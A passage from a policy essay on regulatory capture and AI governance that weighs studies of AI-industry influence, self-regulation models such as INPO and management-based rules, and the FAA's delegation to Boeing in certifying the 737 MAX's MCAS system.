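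He is right about the double standard, but a claim's political purpose doesn't disprove it, just as a firm's motive doesn't prove capture. The claim that industry more often weakens oversight is plausible as a description of what firms ask federal safety agencies for, but it is still a guess about what they get.

### Two studies of AI policy

The most direct evidence on the outcome that experts fear for AI comes from 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues held in early 2024. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Four interviewees worked on EU or UK policy, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewers showed them a list of ways industry might influence policy, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most in AI.

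| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Deciding which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding, jobs and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials deferring to prestigious executives and engineers | 7 |
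| Media capture | Shaping press coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Money or favours for politicians | 4 |
| Information overload | Giving officials more than they can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying or disrupting official processes | 1 |

Interviewees' examples of agenda-setting included companies warning that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China, and proposing their own safety practices as the model for the law. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they have more data than anyone else and can make critics feel they are losing the argument.

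Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. They pointed to attempts to loosen the EU's AI Act by broadly exempting open-source models and raising the computing threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said AI developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, so they weren't trying to protect them with regulation. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

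The first of these reasons is out of date, now that the leading companies have large businesses to protect. The second still partly applies to startups, but not to a rival as rich as Meta. The former staffer also described how regulation could protect large companies. If the law required what they already do, they would pay little extra and their competitors would have to catch up.

The sample was small and not random. People at think tanks and advocacy groups may worry more about weak rules than startup founders do, and the list of channels may have prompted some answers. The counts show how many interviews treated a channel as important, not how well the channel works. Most interviewees did not think US AI policy was captured at the time, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it was.

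In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used news coverage instead. They first listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, including lobbying, hiring former officials, disregarding existing law, and exaggerating what a technology can do. They based the list on research about tobacco, oil and drug companies and on weekly discussions over ten months. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 articles, 25 drawn at random from a collection built by experts and 75 from Reuters coverage around the EU's negotiations over the AI Act and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025.

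They recorded 249 instances, 79 in the experts' articles and 170 in the Reuters ones. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none. The most common categories were efforts to influence public debate and knowledge, and evasion of existing law, including antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The arguments they recorded in support of capture mostly favoured less or later regulation. The most frequent argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15.

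The total depends heavily on judgement. Two researchers read each article separately and at first chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. They agreed on at least one mechanism in another 44 and on none in 35, then settled their differences by discussion. The choice of articles also mattered. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but 3% of the Reuters ones, which probably reflects what each set covered more than how much companies lobby.

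Companies can also use many of the 27 mechanisms without changing any policy, such as complaining in public about unfair rules. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or whether these tactics affect regulation. Their study is a useful catalogue of tactics and arguments, but it can't establish that AI policy is captured. Since a company could lobby for either strict or weak rules, the number of instances also doesn't show which kind of capture is more common.

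### Whether fear of capture is a reason to wait

Some opponents of early AI regulation argue that it would invite capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who rush to protect the public from technology may expose people to a "subtler and more enduring danger". It lists three conditions that make capture more likely, all of which apply to AI: rapid innovation, companies that know much more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms.

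But the same conditions exist before there is a regulator. A company that would know more than an agency also knows more than the legislators deciding whether to create one, and it can use that advantage to block a law or weaken it. The three-part test doesn't easily cover a law that never passes, because policy hasn't shifted, and Wallach notes that the older theorists would not have counted a failure to act as capture. Wei and colleagues' looser definition does cover it.

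In the earlier example, a working regulation was worth 60 to the public, a strongly captured one −10, and no regulation 0. If *p* is the probability of strong capture, the regulation's expected value is 60(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 60 − 70*p*. This is positive until *p* reaches about 0.86, so with these numbers, the risk of capture is a reason to have no rule only if strong capture is more likely than that.

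If lawmakers wait, they could still regulate later, when they know more about the technology. That may be a good reason to wait, but it is unrelated to capture. A later regulator could be captured too, and by then the industry may be richer and its habits harder to change. Grantmakers at a foundation gave Wei and colleagues an example from social media. Facebook had let advertisers target housing ads by race, and the people responsible for enforcing older rules lacked the knowledge and capacity to apply them online. The grantmakers said that each year without enforcement made the lack of protection seem more normal.

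A better reply is that companies have more to gain from influencing a stronger regulator. An agency that only collects safety reports can do little for a company, but one that decides which models may be sold can keep the company's rivals off the market. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a related case against a central AI regulator. It predicts that officials would defer to the firms' expertise. It also argues that AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and many other groups, who might want the regulator to keep AI out of their fields. The agency could therefore end up too strict with AI companies instead of too lenient. However, the paper also notes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new barriers.

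Suppose a regulator with the power to block models would be worth 100 if it worked, and −150 if the leading companies captured it and used it against challengers. If the probability of capture is *p*, its expected value is 100 − 250*p*, which is negative when *p* is above 0.4. If the modest regulator in the first example faced the same risk of capture, the powerful one would be better only if *p* were below about 0.22. Companies would presumably spend more to capture the powerful regulator, so its *p* is probably higher, which further weakens the case for it.

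With these numbers, a 30% risk of capture would make the modest regulator better than the powerful one, but either would still be better than no regulation. The bigger-prize argument is therefore mainly about how much power to give a regulator and how to protect it from influence. Even there, it leaves out who would oppose each kind of influence. If the leading AI companies tried to use a regulator to block open models, Meta and other developers would have good reason to fight them. If the whole industry wanted the regulator to be lenient, no AI company would have the same reason to object, so opposition would have to come from the public, which is much harder to organise.

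## The case for letting companies do part of the checking

Relying on a company's engineers, data and internal checks may be the most efficient way for a regulator to use knowledge that only the company has, even if it looks like capture. Reiss (2014) argues that close ties can give an agency better information, make firms more willing to comply and help officials avoid rules with harmful side effects. Because a hostile relationship has drawbacks too, Reiss would judge a close one against the realistic alternatives.

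### Why regulators depend on companies

McCarty's argument that industry-friendly rules may be the best available came out of the debate over financial reform after the crisis of 2007. His chapter *Complexity, capacity, and capture*, in Carpenter and Moss's 2013 book, describes three camps. One wanted to break up large banks and restrict what they could sell. Another wanted the government to do little beyond ending bailouts. The third wanted to keep the industry's basic structure but give regulators more power and capacity to oversee it. The third camp largely won, but its approach works only if regulators can learn enough about complex firms to supervise them.

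McCarty's later paper, *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), models a legislature deciding whether to give an agency power over a firm. The firm knows what different policies would do, but the agency can find out only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself. In the model, the more complex the field, the closer the outcome comes to what the firm wants.

The legislature may still be right to create the agency. Suppose an activity gives the public benefits of 100 and, without regulation, causes harm of 120. The public is then 20 worse off than under a ban, which would leave a net benefit of zero. An agency that knew as much as the firm could cut the harm to 30, for a net benefit of 70. An agency that depends on the firm might cut it only to 70, for a net benefit of 30. Someone who compared the two agencies might suspect capture in the second, but the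 public is still better off with it than with a ban or no regulation.

McCarty also finds that firms invest less in regulating themselves when the agency's aims differ from theirs, because they fear that the agency will use the results against them. A stricter regulator may therefore learn less. For example, a chemical company might not pay for a study of a hazard if it expects the agency to use the study to justify a limit the company doesn't want.

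Moss and Carpenter accept the argument but say it doesn't hold in every complex field. They give the example of American drug regulation, where they think the information that regulation produces overcomes the problem. A drug company must test a new drug and hand over the results before selling it, so the law creates much of the knowledge that officials need. What the law requires firms to find out therefore partly determines how much a regulator depends on industry.

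### Plans that companies write and governments check

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) describe a way to make firms produce such knowledge. Most regulation either specifies the equipment or methods a firm must use, or limits the harm the firm may cause and lets it choose its methods. Management-based regulation starts earlier, by requiring the firm to study its own hazards and plan how to control them. Often the firm must also follow the plan.

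Rules that require certain equipment work best when firms are alike and their technology is stable, because the same rule then suits them all. Limits on harm work when officials can measure the harm cheaply. When neither is true, requiring firms to plan may be the best option left. This is the case with explosion risk at chemical plants, which differ greatly from one another and can be dangerous for years without having an accident.

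Meat inspection shows how this works. US inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued rules that make each meat or poultry plant chart its production, identify the hazards at every stage and find the points where it can control them. The plant sets a limit for each point, monitors it, and corrects the process when it goes outside the limit. Inspectors may read the plan and the records, take samples and watch the work. The plan doesn't need advance approval, but the government can later find that it breaks the rules.

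Enforced self-regulation is a similar approach, which John Braithwaite proposed in 1982 and developed with Ian Ayres in a 1992 book. Each company writes its own safety rules, a public agency approves them or sends them back, and a company that breaks its approved rules breaks the law. Ayres and Braithwaite expect companies to find cheaper and more effective controls than officials would, and to comply more readily with rules they wrote themselves. Management-based regulation is a broader category that includes plans no official approves and, under a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, plans that firms don't have to carry out. In *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, Coglianese and Nash describe the government as a "meta-regulator" that directs organisations to regulate themselves and keeps the power to judge how well they do it.

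The early results were encouraging but hard to interpret. After the meat and poultry rules took effect, the Department of Agriculture found roughly 10% to 60% less salmonella, depending on the product. Massachusetts reported that toxic emissions fell by 87% during the 1990s. That beat the national average, but so did many other New England states without a comparable law. Coglianese and Lazer warn that these before-and-after figures don't control for other causes.

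Enforcement was poor. Three years into a similar programme for seafood, most fish processors still had plans that didn't comply. The Food and Drug Administration inspected each processor only once a year and usually looked at a single product line. About half the time that line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could check only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth, it found significant violations in 44, and 42 of those plants had not fully analysed their hazards.

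A firm also has a reason to leave out any hazard that would be expensive to fix and that an inspector is unlikely to notice. This is a serious problem for the third view, which relies on the firm because of its private knowledge. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, by Coglianese and Nash, concludes that such methods deserve more use but are unlikely to be reliable enough to become society's main approach.

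### The price of replacing delegation in aviation

Delegation goes further than letting companies write their own plans, because a company's employees carry out official checks on the regulator's behalf. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defended the practice to a Senate subcommittee on March 27, 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people.

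In his prepared statement, reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *The State of Airline Safety* (2023), Elwell denied that manufacturers certify themselves. A manufacturer must always show that its design meets the safety rules. The FAA decides which checks to delegate, keeps authority over the people who do them, and concentrates its own staff on the greatest risks. At the time, 79 organisations could inspect, test and issue certificates for the agency under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Elwell acknowledged that the programme also gives companies more control over their schedules. Congress authorised delegation in 1958 and told the FAA in 2018 to make full use of it.

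Elwell told the senators that the FAA would need 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year to do all the delegated work itself, according to the Associated Press's *FAA defends its reliance on aircraft makers to certify jets* (2019). Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that the agency had chosen "to do safety on the cheap, which is neither safe nor cheap".

The estimate comes from the FAA itself and covers the cost of replacing every delegated check at once. Congress could instead have the agency take back only the checks where a mistake would be most dangerous, which would presumably cost much less.

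Elwell also pointed out that US airlines had recorded one passenger death in more than 90 million flights over ten years. This record makes it hard to argue that delegation is dangerous in itself. But it covers only flights in the United States, so it leaves out the 346 people who died in Indonesia and Ethiopia on an aircraft model the FAA had certified. It also depends on pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers, so it can't show how well delegated certification works.

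### The nuclear operators' institute

The nuclear industry went further than its regulator required. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant, a presidential commission concluded that meeting the legal requirements was not enough and urged the industry to set and police its own standards. Electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do this. One of its leaders told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the industry "had equated safety with compliance with regulation".

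INPO has no legal power over its members. It sends teams of its own staff and people from other companies to inspect each plant. In 1991, it did this about every 17 months. The teams apply standards that are broader and more demanding than the law's, and they give the plant a numerical grade. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists these grades among the reasons INPO works, along with the involvement of chief executives and an exclusive focus on nuclear safety.

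A company that gets a bad report has several reasons to act on it. According to slides from a talk at the think tank CSIS, INPO takes unresolved problems to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to new executives or even a shutdown. Grades also affect what a company pays for insurance. INPO shares its evaluations with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a utility-sponsored insurer that covers plant damage and the cost of replacement electricity. Jack Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the NRC, writes that a US plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible to insure.

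The companies INPO inspects also pay for it and sit on its board, which is an obvious weakness. Some members challenged INPO in its first five years. According to the CSIS slides, a review by senior executives then gave it more authority.

The companies had reason to accept this because an accident at one plant could hurt all of them. A description of INPO in the NRC's records gives this as part of the industry's thinking. Devanney adds that under the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear liability, the plants are in effect one another's insurers. An accident could also turn the public against every reactor. The INPO executive Jeff Place told Gallier (2026), in the interview *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, that each utility runs its plants under a "social license" and that a significant event at any plant creates problems for the whole industry.

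Helping a rival can therefore make sense. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a manager at the power company Exelon who, with his superiors' full support, spent a week advising the operators of River Bend, a plant owned by Exelon's competitor Entergy.

INPO is also backed by a public regulator, the NRC, which licenses plants, inspects them and fines companies that break the rules. In 1990 two members of Congress asked the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, whether the NRC was leaving its own work to INPO. GAO's *NRC’s Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) reports no evidence that the NRC was then using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. NRC inspectors had to read INPO's reports and make sure companies had disclosed any serious problems to the NRC, but were not to base regulatory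 action on the reports.

The auditors did find that the NRC had let INPO's work replace some of its own. The NRC carried out ten special inspections of plant management in 1981, then cut them to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar but more thorough ones. Over two years, it also decided about 12 times not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. INPO's warnings are confidential, so the public might not have learned of these problems. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices anyway. INPO officials said that publicity would make plants less candid. If they were right, this kind of checking gets better information partly because that information is kept from the public.

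The special inspections also had the limitation that they reviewed a plant's management but not its hardware. In 1984 NRC inspectors reviewed the management of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. They failed to spot the potential for a series of equipment failures that later knocked out the system supplying water to the plant's steam generators. The NRC replaced these reviews with inspections that also examined the hardware. An agency that checks only plans and procedures can make the same mistake.

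The industry's results improved. In the 1980s a typical US reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible output and shut down automatically about seven times a year. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that output later reached about 91% and that the average reactor had no automatic shutdowns. In January 2026 Place told Gallier that every year since 2020 the industry had beaten its target for reducing events that might lead to more serious ones.

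Nobody can say how much of this is due to INPO. It inspects every US plant, so there is no comparison group, and the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout. Place himself gives the utilities' teams most of the credit. A reactor also earns nothing while it is shut down, so companies had a commercial reason to prevent breakdowns. They would have less reason to spend money on a rare hazard that doesn't interrupt production.

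### Safety frameworks as drafts for AI law

Both of Coglianese and Lazer's reasons for planning requirements apply to AI. Developers change their methods quickly, so a law that required a particular safeguard might soon be out of date. Officials also can't easily measure how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, because researchers have not settled which tests would show it.

A legislature could instead require each frontier developer to write a safety framework that states which capabilities the developer considers dangerous and what it will do when they appear. Officials could compare the frameworks, learn which tests and safeguards work, and turn the best of these into requirements for every developer. Early frameworks would be drafts, and a company can correct its own document faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

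*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* offers another version of the third view. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that chose to take part. In return, those developers would get some protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

But Wei and colleagues' interviewees gave companies' promotion of their own safety practices as an example of industry setting the agenda. A framework can serve as a draft for the law or keep the law weak, depending on whether lawmakers can demand more than it contains. McCarty's model also suggests that a company that expects its framework to become binding has a reason to promise less in it, or to word its promises vaguely.

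### When relying on companies can work

The regulator has to be able to check what companies tell it. Coglianese and Lazer note that judging a company's plan takes different skills from checking whether the company has installed the right equipment. The government saves money by not doing all the work itself, but it still needs people who can recognise bad work. Private auditors can add to its capacity, though an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient.

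A company must also face a penalty for cutting corners. INPO can threaten a plant with higher insurance costs and its executives with the loss of their jobs, and the NRC can impose fines. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, a White House commission considered recommending a body like INPO for the oil industry. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

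These two conditions help distinguish useful reliance on companies from corrosive capture. Where the arrangement works, company checkers should sometimes report problems that cost their employer money. The regulator should sometimes overrule the checkers, and should take work back from those who do it badly. If none of this ever happens, the regulator is probably saving money by giving up oversight.

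The third condition is that firms suffer from one another's accidents, and AI companies only partly meet it. A disaster at one company could bring strict rules for all of them, much as Three Mile Island threatened every nuclear operator. But AI companies don't insure one another, and a company might win customers from a rival whose model had caused harm.

Competition is already making cooperation harder among newcomers to nuclear power. Place said that companies developing new reactors want to protect their designs, and that INPO is drawing up confidentiality agreements with some of them so that they can talk. The leading AI companies compete for customers and investors with technology they keep secret, so they seem more like these newcomers than like the utilities that founded INPO.

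## What delegation did at Boeing

When delegation works, a company's checkers sometimes tell the regulator things that cost their employer money, but several checkers on the Boeing 737 MAX did not. The case is unusually well documented because congressional investigators collected about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. Readers can follow one piece of software from its design through its approval to the two crashes that followed.

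### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

The FAA has to certify the design of a new type of aircraft before US airlines can fly it. Under delegation, the people who confirm that the design meets the rules may work for the manufacturer.

The FAA used to appoint these people individually. Many were company employees, but each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under ODA, which the FAA created in 2005 and phased in over the next four years, an experienced company appoints and manages them itself. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) says Boeing had about 1,500 of them, whom the FAA then called authorized representatives. Boeing pays and supervises them, but they are supposed to represent the FAA when they check a design.

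ODA also put Boeing managers and advisers between the representatives and the FAA's engineers, partly because the engineers had been getting too many questions. A panel of international aviation authorities, which the FAA commissioned after the crashes, found that this prevented representatives from freely raising concerns. A former Boeing safety engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that engineers used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and he thought that check was gone.

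About 45 FAA employees oversaw the representatives, or one for every 33. Only 24 were engineers, and only six of those were senior. The international panel noted that the office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new to the work.

In 2015 the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation, who audits the FAA, reported that one manufacturer had approved about 90% of the design decisions on its own aircraft. By 2018, according to FAA data that the committee cites, four manufacturers were approving about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. These percentages count all decisions equally. The FAA meant to delegate routine items and keep the novel or dangerous ones, so a high share could be harmless if the FAA kept all the important decisions.

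The FAA had delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft. The tasks it delegated later included safety documents for a new flight-control system.

### How MCAS passed certification

In 2011 Boeing faced a new, more fuel-efficient competitor, the Airbus A320neo. Boeing thought it had no time to develop a new aircraft, so it decided to update the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. The update needed larger engines, which Boeing had to mount further forward and higher on the wings. In some steep manoeuvres, the engines' size and position tended to push the nose even higher, which could cause a stall, in which the wings lose lift.

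Boeing's solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It relied on a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the angle was too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots.

The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down repeatedly. The version of MCAS that Boeing had installed on a US Air Force tanker used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation. Pilots could override that version by pulling back on the controls.

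Whether one sensor was acceptable depended on how dangerous a failure would be. Under FAA guidance, no single failure should be catastrophic. But in its hazard assessment, Boeing did not rate an unwanted activation of MCAS as dangerous enough to require a second sensor. Neither Boeing nor the FAA classified MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought a closer review.

The danger depended on how quickly pilots reacted, and federal guidance assumes that they respond to such a problem within four seconds. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in an internal document that it kept updating until 2018. The same document gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds, so one slow response did not disprove the assumption, but it showed that even a test pilot could take much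 longer. The committee found no evidence that any of the four authorized representatives who knew about the result told the FAA, though no rule specifically required them to.

Boeing also wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. Under a contract with Southwest Airlines, it had to cut the price of each aircraft by $1 million if the FAA required such training. In mid-2013 a group of Boeing employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep using the name within Boeing but to describe the system to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing 737 function. An authorized representative agreed.

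Boeing told the committee in 2020 that it had never hidden MCAS, and that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA about the system by name and described it as new. The committee accepts that Boeing disclosed MCAS, and that MCAS is technically part of the Speed Trim system. The dispute is over how much Boeing emphasized MCAS, which mattered because it helped determine what the FAA's few engineers examined. The inspector general found that FAA engineers did not review MCAS in detail because Boeing had presented it as a modification that would activate only in limited conditions. The certification produced 88 "issue papers" on features of the aircraft, none of them specifically about MCAS.

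Some representatives saw the danger. In December 2015 one asked colleagues whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle-of-attack] sensor failures". Boeing still delivered the aircraft with MCAS depending on one sensor.

On March 30, 2016, Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS that could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6 and activate at low speeds. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about the redesign, and a jury later acquitted him of fraud. FAA test staff knew because the change affected flights they took part in, but they did not tell the other FAA offices.

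In June 2016, after a Boeing test pilot had struggled with repeated MCAS activations, a representative questioned whether pilots could cope with them. Boeing investigated, found "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments, but nobody told the FAA. In another exchange that month, an employee wrongly assured a colleague that MCAS would shut down immediately if the sensor data were faulty.

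In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, which may help explain why representatives kept such concerns inside the company. Representatives also had little formal reason to go to the FAA, since they had raised the concerns internally and broken no rule by stopping there.

The FAA at first kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated the approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some of its information needed correcting, but also delegated approval of the corrected version. It certified the aircraft on March 8.

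On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, but a third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised it and told the crew which switches to use. After the crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

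On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after another sensor failed, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

### Two official verdicts

Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure called the FAA's weak oversight "the pernicious result of regulatory capture" in their report. In 2021, the Department of Transportation's inspector general reached a conclusion that sounds much milder, that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process.

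The Department of Transportation OIG blamed weaknesses in the process itself. The FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in old designs, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Boeing's ODA also did not ensure that its members were independent enough. The FAA accepted all 14 of the auditors' recommendations, but two remain open, including one to update the rule on modified designs.

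The two verdicts are compatible. If an industry has shaped a regulator's procedures, officials can follow them faithfully and still serve the industry. Officials can also follow bad procedures that the agency wrote on its own. The FAA's draft review after the Lion Air crash fits either explanation, because it found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no "noncompliances". Whether "capture" is the right word depends on how the process became so weak and how much Boeing contributed to that.

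### Whether it was capture

The first part of Carpenter and Moss's three-part test is the public interest, which is fairly easy to define here. The law requires aircraft designs to meet minimum safety standards, and one faulty sensor should not be able to bring down an airliner. Evidence that a second sensor would not have made the MAX safer would refute this account. Boeing has since redesigned MCAS to use both sensors.

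The second part is a shift in policy. The rise from 28 delegated tasks to 79 may not be one, because Congress had authorised delegation and a regulator might reasonably hand over more work as a project becomes clearer. It is more worrying that the FAA handed over safety-critical documents it had first decided to keep. The international panel also noted that the FAA had let Boeing approve about 40% of its own certification plans from the start, which did not seem to be common practice with other manufacturers. GAO found that enforcement actions by the FAA's aircraft certification offices also fell by 90% between 2012 and 2019. In 2015 the FAA adopted a policy of using more counselling and training and fewer fines.

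The third part, industry action, is the hardest to show. Boeing lobbied for the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, which widened delegation, but the act cannot explain the MAX's approval because it became law in October 2018, 19 months after the FAA certified the plane.

In 2012 Congress told the FAA to work with industry on improving certification. The FAA set up a committee co-chaired by Ali Bahrami, who managed its office for large aircraft, and a Boeing employee who worked on the company's ODA. The FAA then used the committee's recommendations to draw up plans that included expanding ODA. Bahrami left in 2013 for the manufacturers' trade association and returned in 2017 to run aviation safety at the FAA.

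This was industry action before the certification, and it favoured more delegation. But a general recommendation is only remotely connected to the decision to delegate the MCAS analyses. The reorganisation that came from these plans took effect in July 2017, which was also too late to affect the MAX's approval.

The 2013 meeting is better evidence because Boeing employees chose a description of MCAS to avoid extra certification work, and MCAS got less scrutiny. In a January 2021 agreement that let it avoid prosecution at the time, Boeing also admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

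Deception is an unusual form of capture because fooled officials have not taken the industry's side. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, they do not have to, but the industry must repeatedly turn regulation in its favor. MCAS is only one system, so deception about it does not by itself show capture in this sense.

The committee describes other cases in which the FAA's managers knew about a danger and sided with Boeing. In one, the danger was that fragments from a broken engine could cut the cable that controls the MAX's rudder. In 1997 the FAA warned Boeing that fitting new engines to the 737 would mean reviewing this risk. But in 2016 FAA managers offered Boeing a way to comply without changing the design. At least six FAA specialists refused to agree, and an expert panel judged that the proposal fell below the minimum level of safety. Managers approved it against the advice of at least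 18 FAA officials.

Boeing also removed copper foil that protected the 787's wing fuel tanks from lightning, and built about 40 sets of wings without it before getting the FAA's approval. On February 22, 2019, the FAA office that oversees Boeing rejected the change. Boeing appealed, and a week later FAA management reversed the decision. One FAA official believed Boeing had deliberately built so many wings that a refusal would seem too expensive. Bahrami replied that manufacturers may build what they like at their own financial risk, as long as they don't deliver it without approval.

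These decisions look more like corrosive capture than the approval of MCAS does, because the managers had received the relevant warnings. The evidence is incomplete in both cases. In the lightning case, Boeing's appeal is on record, but appealing is legitimate and the managers may have had the better argument. In the rudder case, the committee found that managers gave their experts no persuasive answer, but it reported much less about what Boeing did to influence the managers.

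Senior officials may also have come to see safety questions as Boeing did, which would be cultural capture. In an FAA survey of its aviation safety staff in 2019–20, 56% of respondents in aircraft certification thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. One employee wrote, "It feels like we are showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons." Only a quarter of the staff responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so. Across the whole safety organisation, however, 71% of respondents said their immediate manager supported safety, so they were not simply faulting everyone above them.

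The case also fits part of Stigler's theory. Because the MAX was legally a modified 737, it was exempt from many of the safety rules that the FAA had introduced since 1967, much as if it were covered by one of Stigler's grandfather clauses. One of the newer rules required a modern alerting system, which helps pilots decide what to do first when several warnings go off at once. The FAA granted Boeing an exception after the company argued that installing the system on the MAX would be impractical and expensive. The exception spared Boeing a cost that a new rival would have to bear, but it also left pilots without a system that might have reduced the confusion on both flights. The loss of safety was probably the more serious harm, because so few companies try to enter the market for large airliners.

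Other explanations don't involve capture. The FAA had too few experienced engineers, its offices did not share what they knew, and years with hardly any deaths on US airlines had made both the agency and Boeing complacent. Capture could have contributed to some of these problems, but so could tight budgets and ordinary mismanagement.

The case for corrosive capture is therefore fairly strong for a few decisions by FAA managers, and plausible for the agency's oversight of Boeing in general. It is weaker for MCAS, because the FAA had delegated so much of its work that Boeing could avoid scrutiny of a dangerous system by making it sound unimportant, without having to win over the officials responsible.

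### The 2020 law and the door plug

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addressed many of the gaps that MCAS had exposed. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including about systems that move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the people a company appoints to its ODA, who may talk to the agency directly. Company supervisors face penalties for interfering with them. The FAA cannot delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave.

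A representative who learned of a ten-second reaction today would be in a much better position to report it, but Boeing still decides the representative's pay. An expert panel set up under the law reported in February 2024 that although Boeing's reorganisation of its ODA had made retaliation harder, managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough decisions.

Congress later loosened one part of the law. The act had given the FAA until the end of 2022 to certify airliners without a modern crew-alerting system. Boeing had not finished certifying two more versions of the MAX and lobbied for relief. Congress lifted the deadline for those versions and required other safety improvements in return. Carpenter and Moss would still be reluctant to call this capture, because elected legislators made the change openly.

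On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX minutes after the plane took off from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an exit that the airline did not need. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing had no record of the removal.

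In June 2025 the board concluded that the accident happened because Boeing had not given its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also blamed the FAA, whose inspections and audits had not made Boeing fix repeated problems with how it removed parts and recorded the work.

This failure was different from the one with MCAS. The FAA had approved a safe design for the door plug, but Boeing built one aircraft incorrectly. Delegation of the final check doesn't explain why that aircraft entered service, because the FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and certified this one itself. By the time it did, cabin panels hid the place where the bolts should have been. Taking the final check back from a company does little good if an earlier mistake is no longer visible.

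### The alternating-weeks trial

An airworthiness certificate, issued as the last step in production, confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. The FAA withdrew Boeing's authority to issue these certificates for the MAX after the two crashes, and for the 787 in 2022 because of poor production quality. Both decisions count in the agency's favour, because a regulator that delegates work has to be willing to take it back.

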